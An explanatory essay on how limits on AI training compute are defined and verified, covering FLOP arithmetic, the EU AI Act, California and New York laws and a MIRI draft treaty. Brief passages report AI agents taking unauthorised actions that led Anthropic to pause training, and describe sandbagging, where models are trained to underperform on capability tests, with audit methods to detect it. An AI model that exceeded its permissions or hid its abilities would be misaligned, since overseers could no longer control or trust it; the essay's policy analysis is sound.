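# How limits on AI training are defined and how compliance is verified

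## What a limit on AI training restricts, and the units it uses

A limit on AI training restricts the computing work a developer may do to create new AI models. A legislature can impose one, countries can agree on one by treaty, and a company can adopt one on its own. These limits usually target frontier models, which are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Existing models stay in use. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT or Claude as they do now.

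In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, disclosed that the company had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The delay affected one stage of work on one model. How much such a delay restrains a company depends on what that stage contributes and what other work continues in the meantime.

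### How developers make a frontier model

A model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed arithmetic procedure that turns an input into an output. Training means adjusting the weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development, in which people design, train and enhance it, and deployment, in which they put it to use.

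Designing a model involves choosing the size of the network, the data and the training method. Developers usually run experiments to make these choices, training small models to learn whether a new method works or a different mix of data helps, and they keep doing so while larger runs are under way. A production run, by contrast, is meant to produce a model that somebody will use. Experiments and production runs can use the same chips and much of the same code.

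Pre-training comes first in a production run and usually takes the most computing. The model receives a very large body of text and other data and repeatedly predicts the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Thousands of chips may work on one run for months, exchanging results. The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not yet follow instructions well.

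Post-training changes that. Part of it is fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of examples of the behaviour its developers want. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, known as rollouts, at a task such as a programming problem. An automatic test, a person or another model scores each rollout, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make rollouts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle repeats across a great many tasks.

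Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. It happens throughout a model's development, as well as after training has finished. For example, generating rollouts is inference, and so is using one model to write training data for another.

A company can deploy a model internally, for its own staff to use, well before deploying it externally to customers. The staff may use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. A rule that applies only at public release would not cover this earlier use.

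*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) divides a company's computing into research and development, internal inference, external inference and monitoring. In its two example disclosures, research on new capabilities uses 66% of the company's computing when unrestricted. Under a slowdown, that share falls to 20%, and serving customers uses 51%. The figures are illustrative, but they show that a limit on development does not have to leave chips idle, because a company can use them for other work.

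Anthropic's measures restrict two separate stages of development, pre-training and internal deployment. The delay applied to pre-training, while smaller-scale research continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that this research will recover some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. Anthropic also adopted an experimental restriction on internal deployment. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

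### FLOP, chip speed and a worked conversion

Limits on AI training are usually set in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model, and it is so large that people write it as a power of ten. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of that year's most powerful systems at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

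Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and it relates to total FLOP as a car's speed relates to the distance it travels. The literature uses the abbreviation "FLOPS" for both, which causes confusion. Because companies own a mixture of chips, analysts commonly convert each type into equivalents of the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. A chip with twice the H100's capacity counts as two H100-equivalents.

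An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a format common in training. No real run sustains that rate, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40% use, the conversion from FLOP to days goes like this:

- One chip: 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
- 1,000 chips: 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
- Time for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP: 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

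A limit in FLOP leaves a developer free to choose how fast to train and on how many chips. At the same rate of use, 10,000 chips would finish the run in about three days, and 100 chips would need more than nine months. At 30% instead of 40% use, the original run would last 39 days, so somebody who knows only the number of chips and the dates of a run can make only a rough estimate of the total FLOP.

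Some definitions measure scale in chips and months instead of FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls AI development "large-scale" if it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. The definition is deliberately not tied to any current chip, because today's industrial hardware may later be consumer hardware. By the arithmetic above, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 2024 frontier.

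### Why rules refer to compute

Limits on AI training focus on compute, rather than on the data, algorithms and skilled people that developers also need, largely because chips are physical objects. A supplier can withhold them and an inspector can count them, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them in buildings that draw a lot of power. Data sets and algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them easily and hide them in a small space. Electricity is physical too, but it has so many other uses that accounting for it would mean prying into many unrelated activities, which is one reason Baker and colleagues prefer to track AI chips.

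A handful of firms also dominate AI chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication depends on, according to Sastry and colleagues. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. A government that wants to track these chips can therefore start with a few companies.

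Sastry and colleagues also say that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. That seems right for counting the chips in a data center, but too optimistic for establishing what they have been used for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find significant challenges in verifying that chips are not being used for large training runs.

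Limits on training compute are meant to address concerns about what a model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt, describes training compute as a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for this in its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper. The most capable models tend to be the ones with the largest training runs, but better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Sastry and colleagues note that the researchers who developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had similar amounts of data and compute to what had been available before. They also warn that a specialised system can be dangerous in a narrow field, including military use, on far less compute than a frontier model needs.

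A fixed compute limit therefore becomes less restrictive over time. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a developer who stays just under the limit can build what would previously have taken twice the permitted amount. Baker and colleagues conclude that limiting compute probably can't hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They think verification can monitor the newest capabilities while others prepare defences, and that the technical rules need periodic reassessment. I read this as an argument that a compute limit is effective only for a time, rather than that it is ineffective.

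### Thresholds, caps and pauses

Many rules apply only above a compute threshold, a set amount of training compute. The mildest of these rules let developers train models of any size as long as they meet certain duties, such as giving notice or testing the model. For example, the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out computing power check the notice before granting access.

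A cap forbids training runs above a threshold, as in Wasil and colleagues' example of an agreement under which no run may exceed a set number of FLOP. A developer that exceeds the cap breaches the agreement even if it reports the run openly. A licence requirement falls between a duty and a cap, because it forbids runs above the threshold unless an authority has approved them. Wasil and colleagues also consider limits on the computing capacity of a data centre, which restrict what a developer could train rather than what it does train.

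A pause stops named activities for a time and may involve no FLOP figure, so its scope depends on which activities it names. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". That is consistent with the delay, which applied only to pre-training for one model. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had already paused training of unreleased models for several weeks earlier in the year, after incidents in which its AI agents took unauthorised actions.

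A pause also needs a condition for ending. Anthropic set a minimum of six weeks and said it would wait longer if its security work had not progressed enough by January. To check a pause, an outsider has to know what kind of work the chips were doing and on what dates, which a total in FLOP would not show.

### What it means to verify a limit

Wasil and colleagues define verification as the ability to detect non-compliance with an agreement. Ideally, a violation would very probably be detected, and before the violator gained any meaningful advantage. They assume the violator is trying to hide something, which makes detection harder than it would be for an honest mistake.

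Converting FLOP to days shows how often inspectors would need to check records to catch a violation early. If 1,000 H100s can complete a forbidden run in 29 days, an inspector who checks every three months may find the violation only after the model has been trained. With 10,000 chips, even a weekly check could come too late.

Detection is also separate from punishment. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, reports apparent violations to governments, which decide how to respond. Baker and colleagues expect a similar division for AI.

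They break detection into two questions. One is whether declared work matches its owner's description and complies with the limit. A company might describe a training run as customer service. MIRI gives the example of an operator who insists that its chips only do inference, when most chips that run models can also train them. An honest description might also cover forbidden work, as when a developer openly declares a model that lacks a required approval and hopes nobody will notice.

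The other question is whether there is undeclared work. It could be running in a declared facility, on chips that the verifying body knows about but whose time the records do not fully cover, or in a data centre that nobody has reported. These two cases need quite different checks, and researchers often address only one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, proposes a way to show that a known cluster ran no undeclared jobs, but does not cover hidden clusters.

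A good answer to one question does little to make up for a poor answer to the other, because a violator will pick the route least likely to be discovered. By Baker and colleagues' reasoning, the whole system is therefore roughly as strong as its weakest part. It may be slightly weaker, since a violator could split one large run across several places and keep each piece too small to notice. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, extends the point to rules that don't mention compute, such as a delay before internal deployment, because a company can break nearly any of them on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

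Outsiders have only limited evidence for Anthropic's declared delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day pre-training begins. It accepts that the company did move something, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus is a reason to credit the declaration, but an outsider who wanted to rule out pre-training elsewhere in the company during those weeks would also need an account of its other chips.

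## Choosing what to limit and at what level

Anthropic could decide for itself what its delay covered. A law or treaty has to bind developers who would rather continue, so its drafters need a measurable quantity for which they can set a threshold. The choice of quantity largely determines when a regulator can check compliance. A regulator can ask about the size of a training run before it starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists.

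### Limits on runs, developers and clusters

Most existing rules use FLOP per training run. A developer has to plan the size of a run in advance, so a regulator can require a notice or an audit while there is still time to act on it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts this as an advantage, as well as the lack of any regulatory burden on developers below the threshold.

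A developer can get around a limit on individual training runs by building a strong model without one very large run. *Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to do so: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using far more compute at inference. Careful counting rules can cover the first three, but a total of training compute won't include extra inference because it isn't training.

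A limit on FLOP per developer per year would remove the incentive to split a run into pieces, since every piece would count towards the same allowance. It would also cover experiments. However, one developer could use its whole allowance on a single frontier model while another used the same amount on small, harmless runs. A company could also get around the limit by dividing itself into several legal entities, unless the rule counted affiliates together. Checking an annual total would mean accounting for all the chips a developer had used that year, including rented ones. Treaty drafters have mostly used other units. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and the thresholds it finds in them apply to total training compute, post-training compute and processing speed.

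Limits on the size of a chip cluster are defined by its processing speed. They are easier to check than limits on training runs because an inspector can count chips without knowing what they are running. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used both kinds of limit. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the order's cluster rule covered providers hosting more than 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. It takes roughly 100,000 H100s to reach that processing speed.

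A cap on a cluster's computing speed works by making a forbidden training run very slow. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, one by Miotti and one by Aguirre, ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre also caps clusters at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and at 40% use the largest legal cluster would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days. Under Miotti's cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the same run would take nearly eight years. In practice, Miotti's cluster cap is much stricter than his cap on runs, if developers can't link several clusters together. But any cluster cap also restricts companies that want a large cluster only to serve customers.

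Some drafters have set thresholds in money. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A cost test becomes more permissive as computing gets cheaper, because $100 million buys more operations each year. New York's original RAISE Act defined large developers by what they spent on compute, but the state replaced that test with one based on annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Revenue is easier for an outsider to establish than spending on a particular model, but it is a poor guide to what a company is training. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train the largest model in the world and still fall below the revenue threshold.

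A drafter can also limit the share of a company's compute that goes to developing new models. Such a limit needs no revision when chips improve, but a company that doubles its stock of chips can double the compute it uses for development and still comply.

### The levels in force and proposed

The European Union uses two thresholds for training compute. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only indicative, and a model that exceeds it but performs only a narrow range of tasks is not general-purpose. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities and poses systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. The provider can contest that classification.

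Rules in California and New York both start at 10²⁶ operations. Under California's SB 53 (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), anyone who trains a model above that level must publish a transparency report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

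New York's duties are similar, though the State Senate's amended bill allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but the state does not have to approve the model. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

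The strictest levels come from a draft treaty by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP.

| Rule | Level in FLOP | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²² | Advance report, approval and monitoring | Proposal |
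| MIRI draft | 10²³ | Ban on post-training of models that predate the treaty | Proposal |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | Ban on training runs | Proposal |
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Indicates a general-purpose model, with duties such as documentation | Non-binding guidance on duties that apply since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with heavier duties | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports; a risk framework for large developers | Enacted September 2025 |
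| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, and a filed disclosure statement for large developers | Effective January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |

None of the laws in the table prohibits a training run because of its size. A developer in Europe may train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP if it meets its legal duties, but the same run would use ten times the compute allowed under the MIRI draft.

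Even proposals that would ban large runs set limits that differ by a factor of 1,000, from 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft to 10²⁷ in Miotti and Aguirre's proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would set the ban at 10²⁵. A thousand H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month but would need almost 80 years for 10²⁷. A ban at 10²⁴ would therefore restrict universities and small companies as well as the largest developers, and inspectors would have far more sites to watch.

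### Why the MIRI draft sets its ban at 10²⁴

The draft treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely. Developers need no permission for training runs below 10²² FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must give the treaty's technical body their training code, data and a FLOP estimate before they start. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must each approve the run in writing. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities.

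The ban would have covered several well-known models. Scher and colleagues estimate the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. They count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ as of mid-2025. The treaty would not withdraw these models, and many could not be withdrawn because their developers have published the weights. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training older models, so people could keep using a published model but not make large changes to it.

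Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They expect 10²⁴ FLOP to be below the dangerous level with 2025 algorithms, and they want a margin below that level because algorithms will improve.

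The 10²² level has a more practical basis. A run of that size would take 16 H100s about a week, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far appeared harmless. The technical body could also watch runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to see whether algorithms were still improving despite the treaty.

Past agreements have set limits below what countries already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. They describe their own numbers as guesses that need further study.

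How persuasive these arguments are depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and on that view losing some useful models matters little by comparison. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 would give the lost models much more weight. The draft partly addresses this loss by letting the technical body authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

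### How better algorithms erode a fixed level

The rate at which better algorithms weaken a fixed limit is uncertain. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that the compute needed for a given ability had fallen by an average factor of three a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves after one year what took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, and after two years what took 9 × 10²⁴. If the factor were six, the two-year figure would be 36 × 10²⁴. The next table shows how much compute at the start would match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in later years.

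| Years after the cap begins | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

At the slower rate, a developer could legally train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 after one year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would fit under the cap after a little over four years. At the faster rate, this would take about two years and seven months, so a treaty that underestimates the rate can stop being useful much sooner than planned.

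The average also hides sudden jumps. Ho and others estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the average rate. Governments would have time to respond to steady progress, but they might get little warning of a jump that large.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, and a fixed threshold that only the leading developers reach today will soon cover many others. This is why *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes 10²⁶ as a threshold intended to rise over time, so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems.

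The same fixed level can become too strict for one purpose and too lenient for another. A transparency law aimed at the leading companies has to raise its level as they grow. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, so that "frontier model" still refers to models at the frontier. A treaty meant to limit what models can do has to lower its level instead.

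A compute cap can be lowered on a schedule. To keep pace with algorithms that become three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years, or to about 2.8 × 10²² if efficiency improved sixfold each year. Nobody knows the rate in advance, so it seems better to tie reductions to evidence of algorithmic progress. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. However, this gives a developer who finds a more efficient method a reason to keep it secret.

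Somebody also needs the power to change thresholds quickly. The AI Act lets the European Commission update its thresholds by delegated act, without a full vote in Parliament. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's council, where the United States and China would each have a veto, approved it.

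A lower cap is harder to verify because small clusters can reach it sooner. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 81 days to reach 1.1 × 10²³. To keep the same margin as the cap fell, inspectors would have to find and monitor ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those undesirable even if it were possible.

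They therefore propose restricting research into better AI algorithms. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute alone would let abilities keep growing through better algorithms. They think such a ban is enforceable because relatively few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills for this work. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. These methods give less definite evidence than counting chips, which makes the research ban the hardest part of the treaty to verify. The treaty's long-term effect still depends on the ban, because the cap on compute will become less effective if algorithms keep improving.

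Under a capability trigger, governments would instead test models regularly and tighten the limits when the results cross a set level. The trigger responds to progress from any source, including undisclosed methods. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, recommends using test results in this way to adjust limits on companies' compute shares.

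### Objections to compute limits

Critics of compute thresholds can fairly call the levels arbitrary. The Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP for general-purpose models, then raised the figure tenfold after a public consultation. Scher and colleagues reply that numerical caps are common in treaties because they avoid disputes over the meaning of vaguer language. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That is a good reason to have a number, but it doesn't help a drafter choose between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. Arbitrariness is a more serious problem for a ban than for a disclosure law, where a badly chosen level creates unnecessary paperwork for some developers.

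Critics also complain that compute limits burden harmless work, since a large training run may produce a dangerous model or a useful medical one. Drafters usually respond with exemptions. New York's law exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, and the EU excludes models that perform only a narrow range of tasks. As a rule gains exemptions, somebody must judge more often what a model is for, which reduces the benefit of using a simple numerical limit.

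The most difficult objection to limiting training compute is that a developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it use more compute on each question, known as inference compute. *Beyond Training* finds that every existing threshold regime attaches its duties to training compute, not inference compute. A lower training threshold helps somewhat because developers start from weaker models, but it doesn't limit how much inference compute they add.

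Scher and colleagues see early signs that AI development may come to depend less on large training runs, such as the models OpenAI designed to reason at length before answering. They say that once somebody has trained a model that can cause catastrophic harm when run, governments must control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. They use this to argue for acting early, but it also means that their limits would do much less once such models exist.

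### Limits on measured capability and assessed risk

A limit on capability applies directly to what a model can do. AI Futures Project suggests measuring this with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. A company might train its models to underperform on the tests, which is called sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks to see if hidden ability appears, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of such training.

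One of its proposals is to restrict which models a company may use for AI research. The company could use only models below a certain score or, more simply, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor can check a date more easily than an ability. The nine-month rule is also stricter when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the newest one. However, the company may still train and keep newer models, which could be stolen. Scher and colleagues consider it already too late to intervene once such a model exists.

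A limit on risk would require a company to keep the estimated chance of a catastrophe below a set figure. AI Futures Project would give several outside assessors the same access as employees and average their estimates of the risk over a coming period. Its illustrative limit is a 1% risk of irreversible AI takeover per company per month. Three companies at that limit would together carry a risk of about 42% over 18 months. AI Futures Project acknowledges that 1% is enormously high, but chose it for a scenario in which unrestricted development carries a 75% risk and regulation in the United States alone could reduce that to around 40%.

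A risk limit is appealing because it rewards precautions. A company that switched to a safer but less efficient method, or withdrew a model that had misbehaved, would lower its assessed risk and could continue working. Under a compute limit, these steps would not affect whether it could continue. AI Futures Project considers a risk limit the best option if done well, but lists serious weaknesses. Companies will press assessors for favourable estimates, and a hostile government could use the process against a company it disliked. Bribery would be easier to hide, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

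SB 53 offers useful criteria for comparing these options. California officials reviewing the law's definitions must consider whether developers can tell before training that a rule will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A training compute limit is simpler than one based on capability or risk, and developers can more easily tell in advance whether it applies to them. It is weaker on outside verification, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing regimes rely on developers' self-reported figures.

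In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would face incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want to target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. They are not certain that the policy's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, so for now they recommend preparation.

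This proposal would leave most AI development alone. It also addresses a weakness of compute caps, because AI systems that can do AI research could find better algorithms faster, which would make a fixed cap less effective sooner. But most of the evidence about how far automation has gone is held by the companies, and a threshold is of little use if the government can't tell when someone has crossed it. Fist and colleagues therefore start with transparency. They want companies to publish information about automated research voluntarily, and would limit legal requirements for public disclosure to how companies manage the risks.

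The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, contains a trigger of this kind. It would require a report on an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research. "Materially" is hard to apply. Two companies with equally capable models could reach different answers, and a regulator would need access to both models to know which was right. The regulator could at least use a compute threshold to identify which models to examine.

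## Counting the compute of one training run

A developer near a compute threshold has to work out how much compute its training run uses. It can estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. Neither method specifies which work to count, and that choice can determine whether a law applies to the model.

### Estimating from the model and its data

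Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, a parameter being one of the numbers that make up its weights. This forward pass is all that a model needs to generate text. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much. The usual approximations are therefore:

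- Training: FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Generating text: FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 1.4 × 10¹³ (14 trillion) tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.4 × 10¹³ = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is 16% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for presumed systemic risk.

The training formula works best for dense models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few parts of the network. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore counts only the active parameters. If the model above had 10¹² parameters but used 10¹¹ for each token, putting the larger number into the formula would give a total ten times too high.

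Repeated data can cause an error in the other direction, because the formula uses the number of tokens processed, not the size of the data set. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens. That makes about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting each token once would give less than 10²¹ FLOP.

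The formula also omits the computation that relates each token to the rest of the input, which grows with the input's length. The omission usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

### Estimating from the chips

The hardware method reverses the earlier conversion from FLOP to days by multiplying four numbers:

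- FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. If 10,000 H100s run at 40% utilisation for 2.1 million seconds, or about 24 days, they perform 10⁴ × 2.1 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same total as before.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four for an outsider to know. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. At those rates, this run would have used between 4.2 × 10²⁴ and 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it could be on either side of the threshold. The developer can measure utilisation, but usually does so from the model's design and the number of tokens it processes per second. The hardware estimate then uses some of the same information as the parameter estimate, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

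A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. A chip that supports 8-bit numbers handles them about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and the European Commission counts operations in all formats equally. A developer that trained in 8-bit but entered the 16-bit peak speed, with the same utilisation, would report about half the real total. Many runs mix formats, so each phase needs its own peak speed. Erben and colleagues say current tools can't separate jobs in different formats that share a chip. They suggest using the peak speed of the lowest-precision format for all of them, which tends to overcount.

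Some experimental networks avoid most multiplications. For one such design, BitNet, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the training formula could fall as low as 0.16. However, they derive that figure from energy savings, and a network can use less energy without doing fewer operations, so the figure is hard to reconcile with a method that counts all operations equally.

The hardware method also counts work that the parameter method misses. After a crash, a developer reloads the last saved copy of the model and repeats the lost steps, and the chip records cover both attempts. The effect seems small. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilisation in Llama 3's training by about 1%. A bigger discrepancy can arise when a developer saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole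 forward pass would raise the work from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. The Commission lets developers leave out this recalculation, so a total based on chip utilisation may need to be reduced.

Erben and colleagues compared both methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both estimates and then averaging the two. They specify the geometric mean in their main text but the harmonic mean in their annex. If one method gave 8.4 × 10²⁴ and the other 1.4 times as much, both of these means would fall just under 10²⁵, while the arithmetic mean would be just over it. A regulator that adopted the proposal would have to specify which mean to use.

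The Commission did not adopt it. Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and they must document their assumptions. An estimate of 8.4 × 10²⁴ is acceptable even if the true total is as high as 1.09 × 10²⁵.

### What the European Commission counts

The AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute. A recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what this covers. Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. For the lower threshold of 10²³, which helps identify general-purpose models, they count only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

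Erben and colleagues start from a narrower principle. They count computation that updates the final model's parameters and computation that creates training inputs specific to that model in its current state.

| Work | European Commission, for the 10²⁵ threshold | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could use the data |
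| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count |
| Failed experiments | Do not count | Do not count |
| Evaluations that don't improve the model | Do not count | Do not count |
| Training a separate model that supplies data | Does not count | Does not count |
| Merging several models | All their training counts | Shared training counts once |

The exclusion for experiments covers compute that improves a model only through what people learn from the experiments. Researchers could use 10²⁴ FLOP to compare training methods, then train a new model from scratch with the best one, and none of that 10²⁴ FLOP would count toward the new model's total. Whether a regulator should add up many small experimental runs is a separate question.

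The count is less clear when a production run goes wrong halfway and the developer returns to an earlier saved copy to continue with different settings. The abandoned steps have no direct effect on the final weights, so they probably don't count, but the Commission's annex has no rule for this case. Erben and colleagues would exclude abandoned steps like these.

Developers must make their first estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If it exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, they must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life, because the Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model. This approach goes somewhat beyond the recital, which refers to work "prior to deployment". Under it, the developer in the example could exceed the threshold after release by using another 1.6 × 10²⁴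 FLOP on updates.

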